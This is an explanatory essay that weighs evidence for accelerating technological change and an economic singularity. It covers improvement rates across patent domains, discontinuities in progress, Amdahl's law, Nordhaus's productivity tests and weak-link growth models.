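In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil applies the law of accelerating returns to "all of technology, indeed to any true evolutionary process". He regards technology as a continuation of biological evolution. He also argues that advances in one technology help speed up others. Computer-aided design, for example, speeds up work on the next generation of computers. He expects the Singularity to come from many technical revolutions acting on one another, not from computing alone.

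Most of his measurements come from information technology, where he thinks the law can be tested most precisely. He plotted the speed per dollar of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century and grouped them by five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional chips to continue the trend.

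Kurzweil also argues that the pattern extends beyond transistors. Magnetic storage depends partly on mechanical improvements, and communications depend on fibre optics and optical switching, yet both grew exponentially. He estimated that the power of wireless communication was doubling every 10 to 11 months. These examples show that exponential growth does not depend on one kind of device. But all of them are information technologies, and he gives no comparable series for steelmaking, farming or construction.

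In Kurzweil's data, the number of Internet hosts, or connected computers, rose from 20,000 to 80,000 over two years in the 1980s and from 20 million to 80 million over two years a decade later. He uses these figures to explain why the Internet seemed to appear from nowhere, arguing that the public overlooked the early growth because the numbers were small. Both fourfold rises, and the thousandfold rise over the decade, amount to one doubling a year, so the relative growth rate did not increase.

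The number of internet hosts also measures adoption, not technical performance. At one doubling a year, 80 million hosts would grow in just over six years to six billion, about one for every person then alive. Growth in adoption has to slow once most potential users have joined, whatever happens to the technology.

Business Insider gives a narrower wording of Kurzweil's law, in which "fundamental measures of information technology follow predictable and exponential trajectories". This version fits his measurements better, but it does not cover technology in general.

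### Lists of milestones

For technology as a whole, Kurzweil relies on a sequence of milestones. The first steps in the evolution of life took billions of years, and major changes during the Cambrian explosion took tens of millions. *Homo sapiens* developed over hundreds of thousands of years. Sharp edges, fire and the wheel took tens of thousands of years. By the year 1000 a fundamental change in technology took a century or two, and by 2001 a few years. Kurzweil concludes that the time between such changes halves every decade.

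From this he calculates that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 pace. The sum behind his figure of a century's progress in 25 years, when extended to ten decades, is 20 + 40 + 80 and so on up to 10,240, which totals 20,460 years. The forecast adds no evidence of its own because it follows from the assumed halving, which depends on the choice of milestones.

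The historian Michael Bess says in *Appendix L* to one of his books that the reasoning becomes absurd if taken literally. In his restatement, progress doubles in 14 years, then again in seven, and so on. If each interval is half the previous one, the intervals add up to 28 years, at which point progress becomes infinite. That would be a finite-time singularity, although Kurzweil says growth rates stay finite.

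A more basic problem is that the way people choose milestones can produce the apparent acceleration. People remember recent inventions more easily and more readily divide them into separate steps. A list might have a single entry for fire but separate entries for the transistor, the integrated circuit and the World Wide Web.

A simple calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose people have made one important invention every year for 10,000 years, with no acceleration. A historian listing important inventions includes each one with a probability of 10 divided by its age in years. An invention from 100 years ago then has a 10% chance of being included, and one from 1,000 years ago has a 1% chance.

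| Age of the inventions | Actual number | Expected number on the list | Average gap on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 100 years | 90 | 23 | 4 years |
| 100 to 1,000 years | 900 | 23 | 39 years |
| 1,000 to 10,000 years | 9,000 | 23 | 390 years |

The gaps appear to shrink tenfold from one period to the next, although the true rate never changed. Historians using the same rule in 1500 or 1900 would have found a similar acceleration leading up to their own time.

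Modern societies surely produce more inventions a year than Stone Age ones did. But we cannot tell from a list of milestones how much of the apparent long-term acceleration is real, or whether it is continuing. A fair test would require defining what counts as a milestone before looking for examples.

The LessWrong discussion *Is technological change accelerating?* shows how easily people reach opposite conclusions without such a rule. One participant thought that the years from 1890 to 1905, with radio, cars and the discovery of radioactivity, made almost every other period look slow. Another answered with a list of mid-twentieth-century technologies, including lasers, transistors, optical fibre and satellites. A third felt that new technology arrived more often than in their parents' time.

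### How fast different technologies improve

Measured performance is a better test of whether rapid improvement is typical. Christopher Magee and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) divide technology into "domains", such as electric motors and magnetic resonance imaging, each of which performs one function using one body of knowledge. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) describes 73 performance measures in 28 domains. The measures all grew exponentially, but at widely different rates.

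The rates of improvement in the 28 domains range from about 3% to 65% a year. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017) reproduces them from the work of Benson and Magee. The optical transmission of information, the Sydney chip's field, improved fastest, at 65.1%, so it is the least typical of the domains, at least by this measure.

Since 28 domains are a small part of technology, the MIT researchers looked for a way to estimate the others. Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, found that technologies improved faster if their patents were more important, more recent and quicker to attract attention. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, extended the approach to almost the whole American patent system:

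1. They sorted about five million patents from 1976 to 2015 into 1,757 domains, using the overlap between two classification systems.
2. They calculated each patent's centrality, a measure of how often it lies on a chain of citations connecting other patents.
3. They took 30 technologies with known improvement rates and fitted a formula that predicts the rate from the average centrality of a technology's patents.
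4. They applied the formula to all 1,757 domains.

The average estimate was 19% a year, but more than 60% of the domains improved by less than 12.5%. A small number of very fast domains pulled the average up. Singh and colleagues express performance as e^(kt), where *k* is the improvement rate and *t* the time in years, so a 60-fold gain takes ln 60 / *k* years. This gives very different waiting times:

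| Domain | Estimated rate per year | Time for a 60-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Network management | 228.8% | 2 years |
| Routing and switching in computer networks | 113.9% | 4 years |
| Fibre-optic transmission | 44.9% | 9 years |
| Semiconductor devices | 42.6% | 10 years |
| Average of all domains | 19.2% | 21 years |
| Batteries and fuel cells | 13.3% | 31 years |
| Electric motors | 8.8% | 47 years |
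| Pharmaceuticals | 7.1% | 58 years |
| Mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment | 1.9% | 215 years |

Only 201 of the 1,757 domains improved faster than 36.5% a year, the rate the researchers associate with Moore's law. Fibre-optic transmission was one of them. This fast group included 61% of the domains in computing and communications (106 of 174), but only 6% of all other domains. Someone who judges technology in general by the Internet is therefore judging it by some of its fastest-improving domains.

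The published version of the study gives slightly different numbers. MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change* reports annual improvement rates from 2% to 216%, with integrated chips at 42%, but more than 80% of domains still improve by less than 25% a year. A Wall Street Journal article on the research, discussed in Supply Side Liberal's *What the Typical Rate of Improvement in Various Technologies Means* (2021), pointed out that robotics, at 18.5%, was slightly below average. The same article described unpublished work on energy by Farmer's group. Solar power now costs 0.1% of what it did per watt 70 years ago, while nuclear power has become more expensive. Solar's fall in cost works out to about 9% a year.

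The highest estimates deserve caution. The technologies with known rates account for less than 15% of American patents, and researchers have rarely measured performance in software over long periods, yet all 20 of the fastest domains involve software. An estimate of 228.8% is far above 65%, the highest of the 28 measured rates, so it extrapolates well beyond the data that support the formula. Supply Side Liberal suggests testing the formula by choosing domains at random and studying their performance in detail.

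Some lower estimates look doubtful too. Singh and colleagues estimate that internal combustion engines improve by 14% a year, which would make them 64 times better in 30 years. In Communications of the ACM, Denning and Lewis see no technical path to a car that travels 1,600 miles on a gallon of petrol, which would be about 64 times better than the most efficient cars of the time. The two claims may be compatible, because an engine can improve in weight, cost or emissions without a similar gain in mileage. The rate of improvement therefore depends heavily on what we measure.

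None of these estimates can show acceleration, because the method gives each domain a single rate for the whole period. The researchers consider this reasonable because measured performance in individual technologies tends to fluctuate around steady exponential growth. If that pattern is typical, we should expect other technologies to improve at various constant rates, most of them much lower than the Internet's. The longer series of Nagy and colleagues remain an exception, but they too come from information technology.

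The results also bear on Kurzweil's claim that growing investment raises the growth rate. The number of patents in a domain, a rough indicator of research effort, explained only about 2% of the variation in estimated improvement rates. Singh and colleagues also cite a finding from *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (Magee, Basnet and colleagues, 2016) that exponential improvement continued even where the number of patents did not grow exponentially. Patents are an imperfect substitute for spending, and comparing domains cannot show what would happen if one received more money. Still, neither result suggests that research effort is the main reason some technologies improve quickly.

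### How often a single measure jumps

A technology might also be untypical because it has suddenly jumped ahead of its own past trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) looked for such jumps in 38 trends, including the group's telecommunications series. The researchers again measured jumps in years of previous progress, so 100 years' worth of progress in five years counts as a jump of 95 years.

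AI Impacts (2019) found a jump of at least ten years' progress in 20 of the 38 trends. In 12 of the 38 (32%), there was a jump of at least a century's progress that clearly departed from a well-established trend. These figures are probably too high for technology in general, since AI Impacts looked for technologies with sudden progress. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate survey on LessWrong, counted big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies (24%). Even in the trends AI Impacts selected, large and clear jumps made up only 14% of total progress on average.

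A very large jump is therefore uncommon but not extraordinary, and it can happen without a wider acceleration. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events behind the largest clear jumps. The oldest is the Pyramid of Djoser, from about 2650 BC. Egyptian builders soon raised the height record to 146.5 metres, but nobody built anything taller for almost four thousand years.

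The other nine events fall between the 1850s and 1987. They include the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, nuclear weapons and a superconductor that worked at a much higher temperature than earlier ones. The list is too small and selective to show whether jumps are becoming more common. The concentration of events in recent centuries could reflect general acceleration, but it could also reflect the much more detailed records for that period. The researchers also did not choose their cases at random, and the list contains no event after 1987, although several of the series continue into the 2010s.

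Some jumps come from steady trends that cross a threshold. By 1919 aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they could not set a transatlantic speed record until they had the range to cross. The first non-stop crossing was about four times as fast as the quickest passenger liners, so years of gradual improvement appeared in the record all at once. Supply Side Liberal gives a similar explanation for bursts of change in the wider economy. A new technology improves steadily until it is enough better than the old one to justify the cost of switching, and then many users switch within a short time.

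The size of a jump also depends on the curve used to extend the past trend. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend for British warships. But the warships had grown more like a hyperbola, which would have reached infinity in the late 1860s, and the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve. Although the curve was approaching a singularity, ship size then stagnated. The owners could never fill the *Great Eastern*, and Grace believes about forty years passed before anyone built a larger ship.

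### When one part of a task gets faster

Even if networks are not typical of technology in general, they could still speed up progress in all other technologies. Technologies certainly help one another. Singh and colleagues suggest that domains with central patents may improve faster because they benefit more from advances elsewhere, and the Wall Street Journal article cites better lasers as a main reason chip circuits kept shrinking. It is harder to determine how much of a gain in one technology carries over to others.

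Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, studied a version of this problem in 1967. He wanted to know whether several slow processors working together could replace one fast processor. Some parts of a program must run in sequence, and extra processors do nothing for them. If a part that takes up a fraction *f* of the original time becomes *s* times faster, the whole task becomes faster by a factor of

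1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Under Amdahl's law, the gain from speeding up one part of a process is limited by the share of time that part takes. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and the team spends ten of them moving data over a network. A network that is 60 times faster cuts those ten days to four hours, but the other 90 days remain. The whole project becomes 1 / (0.9 + 0.1/60), or about 1.11, times as fast. An infinitely fast network would give almost the same result.

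| Share of time spent on the network | Overall gain from a 60-fold faster network | Gain from a second 60-fold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 times | 1.002 times |
| 50% | 1.97 times | 1.02 times |
| 90% | 8.7 times | 1.15 times |
| 99% | 38 times | 2.6 times |

A second improvement of the same size adds much less because the network already takes up a smaller share of the task's time. Further gains in one technology therefore carry over less and less to the whole task, unless other parts of the work improve too.

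The computer scientist John Gustafson replied to Amdahl that people often use extra computing power to take on larger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. Suppose the research team still spends 90 days on other work and ten on the network, but now moves 60 times as much data in those ten days. If we count each unit of data as work, its total output rises from 100 units to 90 + 600, or 690, which is a gain of 6.9 times instead of the 1.11 times given by Amdahl's method.

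The right figure depends on whether the extra data are useful. Denning and Lewis explain that large searches, email services and similar tasks can be divided into many independent pieces, so more processors allow more work. A laboratory that needs only one file gains little from receiving 60. Gustafson's argument also covers only how much work people do, so separate evidence is needed to show that the additional work improves other technologies.

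Even communication does not become 60 times faster when bandwidth increases 60-fold. Bandwidth is how much data can enter a link each second, while delay is the time a signal needs to reach the other end. As AI Impacts notes in its telecommunications study, light in a fibre travels at roughly 70% of its speed in empty space. At that speed, about 210,000 km a second, a request to a computer 10,000 km away and the first part of its reply take at least 95 milliseconds in total, whatever the bandwidth.

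If a home connection went from 10 to 600 megabits a second, a 4-gigabyte film from that computer would arrive in 53 seconds instead of 53 minutes, nearly the full 60-fold gain. A small web page of 100 kilobytes would take 97 milliseconds instead of 175, only 1.8 times faster. Most of the remaining time is delay. If signals travelled at the speed of light in empty space, the delay would fall by 30%, and no further reduction would be possible over the same distance.

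The first transatlantic telegraph greatly sped up short messages but not long ones. According to Grace, in 1858 it sent a 98-word message in 16 hours, when the fastest ships took more than a week. But sending more than about 1,400 words would have taken longer by telegraph than by ship.

### Chips, systems and users

Denning and Lewis apply the same reasoning to computing as a whole. They argue that exponential growth has to occur at three levels: chips, complete computer systems, and the communities that adopt them. Faster chips help little in a computer whose memory or cooling cannot keep up, and a supercomputer's speed depends on at least eight technologies besides its chips. Faster computers also have little effect if few people use them.

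For example, many devices use a converter that turns a continuous signal, such as sound, into numbers. As logic circuits become faster, the converter eventually becomes too slow to keep up with them, and engineers have to look for new ways to sample the signal. Memory can cause a similar problem if it doesn't deliver data to the processor in time. Engineers have to find and remove new bottlenecks in each generation of computers.

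Between 1946 and 2009, calculations per computer and calculations per unit of energy both doubled about every 1.57 years. This is good evidence that whole computers, and not only their best components, improved exponentially. Adoption also had to keep pace, because the cost of a chip factory doubled about every four years and manufacturers needed enough buyers to pay for it.

Denning and Lewis expect exponential growth in computing to continue for decades, partly because companies move to new technologies as old ones approach their limits. But they think information technology may be the only field able to sustain exponential growth at all three levels. A chip consists of huge numbers of identical parts, and engineers can double their number by making them smaller. Few other products are built this way. Magee's group finds exponential improvement almost everywhere, but it is often so slow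 that doubling takes ten years or more. On both accounts, the fast-improving computer industry is a poor model for the rest of technology.

The progress of technology in general also depends on how we combine individual rates. Take two technologies that both start at 1, one growing by 5% a year and the other by 50%:

- If we add their levels, the total grows by 27.5% in the first year and by almost 49% a year after a decade, because the faster technology comes to dominate the sum.
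- If we multiply the levels and take the square root, the result always grows by about 25.5%.
- If a product needs equal amounts of both, its performance can grow by only 5%.

The sum has accelerated even though neither technology has. Anyone who reports general acceleration from a combined index should therefore show that it is not just the effect of adding technologies that each improve at a constant rate. One way to weight different technologies is by spending, which makes the index also reflect bottlenecks between sectors of the economy.

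Other weights have their own problems. A participant in the LessWrong discussion suggested tracking the share of economic activity that uses recent technology, but found that this didn't work for tomatoes. A genetically modified tomato could have any of several ages, because agriculture is thousands of years old, tomatoes have grown in much of the world for about 500 years, and genetic modification might count as five or 50 years old.

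### Chess and the choice of scale

A gain in a technology can also produce a smaller gain in what people use it for. In a 2018 article for Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, the computer scientist Ed Felten gave the example of chess programs. Computing power had grown by about 60% a year for several decades, and chess algorithms had also improved exponentially. Yet the playing strength of the best programs rose almost linearly over more than 30 years.

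Felten measured strength with the Elo rating, which chess organizations use to compare players. We expect a player rated 100 points above another to win 64% of their games. When exponential growth in computing produces a steady gain in Elo points, each doubling of computing adds about the same number of points. AI Impacts also found no jump in the ratings between 1984 and 2018 equal to more than ten years of progress.

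Felten used the example to question the intelligence explosion. If designing better machines resembles chess, a much more intelligent machine might be only slightly better at design, and machine intelligence would grow barely faster than linearly. He acknowledged that nobody can be certain the comparison holds, but he thought similar diminishing returns very plausible.

The conclusion depends on the scale. A 64% chance of winning corresponds to odds of 64 to 36, or about 1.78 to 1. Elo ratings work in such a way that every further 100 points multiply the odds by 1.78 again, and 400 points multiply them by ten. We can therefore describe the same improvement against a fixed opponent in three ways:

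| Lead in Elo points | Odds of winning | Expected share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

If a chess program gains 400 Elo points every decade, its rating rises in a straight line, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially and its share of wins levels off. Felten calls Elo the natural measure of chess skill, and it is convenient for predicting results. But a defender of the singularity hypothesis could call the odds equally natural and say that exponential inputs produced exponential outputs. Chess results cannot show which of these scales resembles the ability to design machines.

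The same choice of measure arises for networks. A 60-fold gain in bandwidth means 60 times as much data per second, or about six doublings, but it may make no difference to someone whose films already play without interruption.

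## Measuring acceleration across the whole economy

Statistics on the whole economy weight each technical gain by how much people spend on the things it improves. A 2% gain in housing, food and transport can therefore count for more than a 60-fold gain in a minor component. Nordhaus insists on this weighting because much of the computer science literature on the singularity follows single quantities, such as processing speed or storage. Economic statistics also avoid the selection that distorts headlines and lists of milestones, because statisticians publish them on a fixed schedule whether progress was fast or slow. If most technologies began to improve faster, or if a few sped up the rest, economies should eventually get more output from the same work and equipment.

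### What total factor productivity captures

Output can grow because people work more, because firms use more machines and buildings, or because they get more out of what they already have. Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is the last of these, and economists calculate it by subtraction:

TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share × growth in capital) − (labour's share × growth in labour)

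The shares are the fractions of national income that go to the owners of capital and to workers. Suppose output grows by 3%, capital by 4% and labour by 1%, and the shares are 35% and 65%. TFP then grows by 3 − 1.4 − 0.65, or 0.95%. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) puts average TFP growth in American private business at 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023. At that rate, TFP doubles in about 58 years.

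TFP is a remainder, so it includes everything the other two terms leave out. It rises when workers move from badly run firms to better ones, and any error in the capital figures affects it too. General acceleration should raise TFP growth, but a rise could also have other causes.

### What it misses

The usual objection to productivity figures is that they overlook the benefits of digital technology. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, argued in 2015 that Silicon Valley was producing an explosion of productivity that nobody could measure well. Part of the problem is accounting for quality. If a phone costs the same as last year's but does more, statisticians should record a fall in its quality-adjusted price and a rise in output. As of 2016, the American statistics office made no explicit adjustment of this kind for mobile phones, even though a phone camera that cost the manufacturer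 about $20 was as good as a separate camera costing perhaps $100 to $200.

Economic statistics also miss some of the value of free services. A free map or search engine adds to measured output only through advertising, however much its users value it.

Nordhaus estimates how large these errors could be. In 2002 businesses bought 77% of the information technology sold in the United States. If better software lets an airline fly more passengers with the same planes, the gain appears in the airline's productivity even if statisticians misjudge the software. The remaining errors concern consumers' purchases, which were about 2.5% of total output. If the official figures understated productivity growth in those products by 10 percentage points a year, which Nordhaus considers an upper limit, they would understate total growth by 0.25 points. (Nordhaus gives 0.025, apparently because of a misplaced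 decimal point.) An error of 0.25 points is about a fifth of average TFP growth, but it is far too small to conceal an explosion. A constant error could not conceal an acceleration, since it would lower measured growth equally in every year.

Delay is harder to rule out. Firms have to bear the cost of retraining staff and reorganizing their work before a new technology raises their productivity. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and Nordhaus thought this was almost as true three decades later. Flat TFP growth is therefore better evidence about technologies that firms adopted ten or twenty years ago than about the newest ones.

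### Substitution in Nordhaus's model

The economic version of the singularity hypothesis depends on how easily information can replace other things. Nordhaus's model makes this precise. The economy produces output *Y* from labour and information capital *K*. Technology makes capital more effective at a constant rate *h*, people invest a constant fraction *s* of output, and labour grows at a rate *n*. If α is capital's share of income, output grows at the rate

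g = α · (h + s · Y/K) + (1 − α) · n

The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour determines what happens to α:

- If it is below one, α falls toward zero and growth falls toward *n*. Output per person stops growing, however fast computers improve.
- If it is exactly one, α stays the same and growth settles at n + h · α/(1 − α). With an α of 35%, an *h* of 10% and no growth in labour, this is 5.4% a year.
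- If it is above one, α rises toward one and growth approaches h + s · Y/K. Output per unit of capital now rises at the rate *h*, so the growth rate keeps rising too.

In the last case, the growth rate eventually rises exponentially, as in Kurzweil's double exponential, so output stays finite at every date. In the simulation with an *h* of 10% and an elasticity of 1.25, growth exceeds the chart's range after about 70 years. Workers' share of income falls toward zero, but wages are growing by 200% a year by year 80 because output grows faster than that share shrinks. Nordhaus dates the singularity to when growth passes 20% a year, which happens in the simulation at about the time capital's share passes 80%.

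A shift in consumer spending toward fast-improving products could also raise growth, but it could never produce a singularity, because the economy as a whole cannot grow faster than its fastest-growing sector. Nordhaus examined 89 categories of American consumer spending from 1929 to 2012, but found a slight tendency for categories to lose spending share as their relative prices fell. This reduced consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

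### Six tests for an approaching singularity

Nordhaus derived tests from the model and applied them to American data. The results below come from his 2017 revision, which has data up to 2014 or 2015.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | American data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above one | Estimates for 1948–2014 range from 0.66 to 1.12, depending on the method | Ambiguous |
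| Rising productivity growth | TFP growth peaked in the 1950s and was about 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Rising share of income going to capital | Up by nearly 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive, but 80% is about a century away |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | The ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Rising share of information capital in all capital | Rising overall, though the share of computers has recently fallen | Positive, but more than a century away |
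| Productivity accelerating outside information technology, a sign of unmeasured progress | 8% a year in computers and electronics in 1987–2014, but no general acceleration elsewhere | Negative |

Nordhaus's list of indicators changed between versions of his paper. Futurism reported that the 2015 version had seven, including an accelerating fall in capital goods prices, and that the data matched only two. A forum discussion, *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, also describes a test of whether wage growth is speeding up. The 2021 article has neither test. Its six indicators match the 2017 list, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*. Nordhaus concluded in all three versions that the singularity is "not near", though he called the conclusion tentative in 2021.

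In *Failed Singularity Model*, Hanson reviewed the 2015 version and judged that the data contradicted four of its six predictions. He added that the best estimates put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital below one, which alone would rule out this kind of singularity. But he noted that many other economic models of a singularity are possible, and asked readers for a simple one that fits the data better. The tests are therefore evidence mainly against the process Nordhaus modelled, in which information capital gradually takes over from labour.

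Some of the results are also less clear than they appear in the table. The rise in capital's share may come partly from housing or measurement errors, as Nordhaus acknowledges, so it is weak evidence for a singularity. The ratio of capital to output is equally weak evidence against one. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab dropped that test because each unit of capital would probably produce increasing output as a singularity approached, which would make the ratio fall. In the last stage of Nordhaus's own model, output per unit of capital rises at 10% a year.

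The clearest result is for productivity growth, which rose from the late nineteenth century to the 1950s and has since fallen, even as computing costs dropped by about half every year.

### How much warning the tests could give

Nordhaus claims that his tests can give early warning. They would in his model, because the rate of technical progress and the elasticity stay constant, and capital's share takes decades to rise. He got his date of about 2100 by extending the recent rise in that share in a straight line.

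A sudden change in what machines can do would make past trends a poor guide. An example from Nordhaus supports this objection. If an airline replaces two pilots with one, output per pilot doubles, and if it then replaces the last pilot with a computer, output per pilot becomes infinite. Someone tracking pilots' productivity would have seen an ordinary improvement just before the last pilot was replaced.

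A participant in the forum discussion objects that Nordhaus relies on a small amount of fairly short-term data and a model with strong assumptions. They still count the results as evidence against an early singularity. They would put the probability of one before 2100 below 50% on economic arguments alone, but still think there is a meaningful chance that it comes soon.

The strength of the evidence from these tests depends on the version of the hypothesis. Seventy years of slowing productivity growth is strong evidence against the version in which technology in general has been accelerating for decades, because the slowdown would be very surprising if that were true. It is almost no evidence for or against an intelligence explosion that begins inside AI laboratories, because productivity figures from before the explosion would look much the same whether or not one was coming.

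### More researchers for the same growth

Growth can stay steady while the effort behind it changes greatly. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb defined research productivity as the growth rate of a technology, or of TFP, divided by the number of researchers working on it. Keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s, so research productivity in chips fell by a factor of more than 18. In the American economy as a whole, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while TFP growth had, if anything, declined, which meant that research productivity halved about every 13 years.

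A standard equation explains how this can happen. Let *A* be the level of technology, *S* the number of researchers and θ a constant. The growth rate of technology is

g = θ · S / A^β

If β is positive, each improvement makes the next percentage gain harder to find. For *A* to grow at a constant rate, *S* has to grow β times as fast. For example, if β is 3 and TFP grows by 1.2% a year, the number of researchers has to grow by 3.6% a year, doubling every 19 years. If the number of researchers stopped growing, TFP growth would halve within about 28 years and keep falling.

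A constant doubling time therefore doesn't show that a technology will keep improving by itself. A country can send more people to university or hire from abroad to make its number of researchers grow faster than its population, but not forever. If each advance made the next one easier (a negative β), a constant number of researchers would produce the hyperbolic growth that leads to a finite-time singularity. Nordhaus notes that economists who study growth data have not taken models of that kind seriously, partly because productivity growth has not accelerated.

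The finding is about percentage growth, as is acceleration in the relative sense. In absolute numbers, each chip researcher today adds far more transistors than one in 1971 did.

### World output over thousands of years

Growth over the last seventy years looks very different from growth over the last ten thousand. In a 1993 paper, the economist Michael Kremer found that for most of history, the growth rate of the world's population rose roughly in proportion to its size. He explained this by assuming that more people have more ideas and that, until recently, better technology mainly allowed more people to survive. Better technology therefore led to more potential inventors, who improved technology faster.

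Kremer tested the explanation on regions that rising seas had separated at the end of the last ice age. If population drives invention, the largest region should have had the most advanced technology by the time Europeans reached the others, from around 1500. As predicted, Europe, Asia and Africa together were the most advanced, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, in that order.

In a 2000 paper, Hanson instead fitted two million years of estimated world output with three periods of exponential growth, based on hunting, farming and industry. Output in each period grew roughly a hundred times faster than in the one before. On this view, the growth rate jumped twice and was steady in between. David Roodman (2020) returned to a single accelerating curve, but allowed for random shocks. His median estimate for when the curve goes to infinity was 2047. As with the long series in information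 technology, both descriptions fit the past but lead to different expectations about the future.

These studies contain the best evidence that humanity's growth as a whole has accelerated in the relative sense, but the early figures are rough. Most estimates of ancient output are population estimates multiplied by an income near subsistence, so they add little to the population record.

The acceleration also weakened in the twentieth century. The economist Angus Maddison estimated that world output grew by almost 5% a year from 1950 to 1973 and by about 3% a year in the following decades. The population growth rate peaked in the 1960s and has since fallen by more than half, as lower birth rates meant that better technology no longer led to more inventors.

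The forum participant who questioned Nordhaus's data also doubts Roodman's forecast, because Roodman does not model the tendency of fast and slow periods to persist. The participant thinks accounting for the roughly 40 years of relative stagnation would make the forecast date at least 20 to 40 years later. The participant also thinks population growth may have driven the earlier acceleration. If so, the acceleration would not resume by itself, but it might if machines could do the work of additional researchers.

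### Weak links

Jones (2026) observes in *AI and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive. American economic growth has stayed near 2% a year over 150 years that brought electricity, cars and computers. Jones's explanation is that production consists of many tasks, nearly all essential, and output depends on the ones that people do worst, which he calls weak links.

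Jones and Tonetti turn the idea into a formula. Suppose a group of tasks accounts for a share *s* of the economy, and machines become infinitely productive at all of them. If σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks and is below one, total output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

| Tasks that machines do with infinite productivity | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
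| Software (2% of the economy) | 0.7% more output | 2% more | 6% more |
| All cognitive work (a third of the economy) | 14% more | 50% more | 238% more |

These are one-time gains. If σ were one or higher, infinite productivity in even one task would make total output infinite.

When σ is exactly 0.5, the same reasoning gives Amdahl's law, with shares of spending in place of shares of time. The law gives an estimate of how much the chip's promised gain would have raised total output. Communication equipment, telecommunications and Internet access made up 2.3% of American consumer spending in 2015. If a sector with that share of the economy became 60 times more productive, total output would rise by a factor of 1 / (0.977 + 0.023/60), or about 2.3%, slightly more than the American economy grows in an ordinary year.

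The size of σ is therefore crucial. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, relying on studies that mostly find an elasticity below one between capital and labour. They also cite the income that businesses earn from computers, which rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% of the private economy in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0%. The quantity of computing power grew enormously, but its price fell so much that total payments for it shrank relative to the economy. With an elasticity above one, the share would have risen.

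In the model, past growth came mostly from moving tasks from people to machines. The authors estimate that machines improve at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people do at theirs. If American businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, they would have lost at least 87% of the TFP growth up to 2023, even with the same improvements in machines.

This estimate is fragile. The paper had no direct data on which tasks businesses had automated, so it relied on research by ChatGPT, which it calls a "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation was half as high as estimated, the estimated minimum gap between machines and people in private business drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

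Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which automation speeds up research, which in turn speeds up automation. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy develop like the computer industry, income becomes infinite around 2060. Even then, growth explodes late because machines must first take over the last tasks that limit output. If people had to keep doing just 5% of tasks, infinite productivity in the other 95% would raise output about 3.6-fold, assuming an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.3. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks.

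Such dates depend heavily on the assumptions, and the authors describe their March 2026 draft as preliminary. Earlier that month, Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cited much lower figures from the paper, with output 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion perhaps detectable some time after 2100. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that even the fastest scenario, with growth of 13% a year by 2040, assumes that automation comes too late. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%.

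Weak links do not rule out a singularity in theory either. In the model of *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), firms collect data as they produce, and the data make machines better at more tasks. Output can then become infinite in finite time, even though tasks are complements at any given moment. Neither data nor capital could achieve this alone, but each speeds up the accumulation of the other. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another model in which a singularity can happen despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. The disagreement is therefore about whether machines will eventually do nearly every task, and how soon, which the past growth of computing speeds cannot settle.

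If the explosion comes only when machines take over the last essential tasks, productivity statistics may look ordinary until shortly before it. That possibility strengthens the objection to Nordhaus's claim of early warning.

### Productivity in 2026

Stanford Digital Economy Lab updates twelve indicators every month. Five of them cover three of the signs on Nordhaus's list, and the lab added the other seven. In July 2026 it saw "no decisive evidence" of a transformation. Output growth was near its historical average, and neither TFP growth nor labour productivity growth showed a break from recent levels. The full ratings were:

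| Rating | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong evidence | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild evidence | Real interest rates; information equipment's share of all equipment; software's share of software and research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Output growth; TFP growth; labour productivity growth; total energy use; two measures of capital's share along whole supply chains |

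The two supply-chain measures trace each dollar spent on a product back through all its suppliers and add up the share that goes to owners of capital instead of workers. If machines could build electronics without human help, that share would reach 100% for electronics, but it has been flat or slightly falling.

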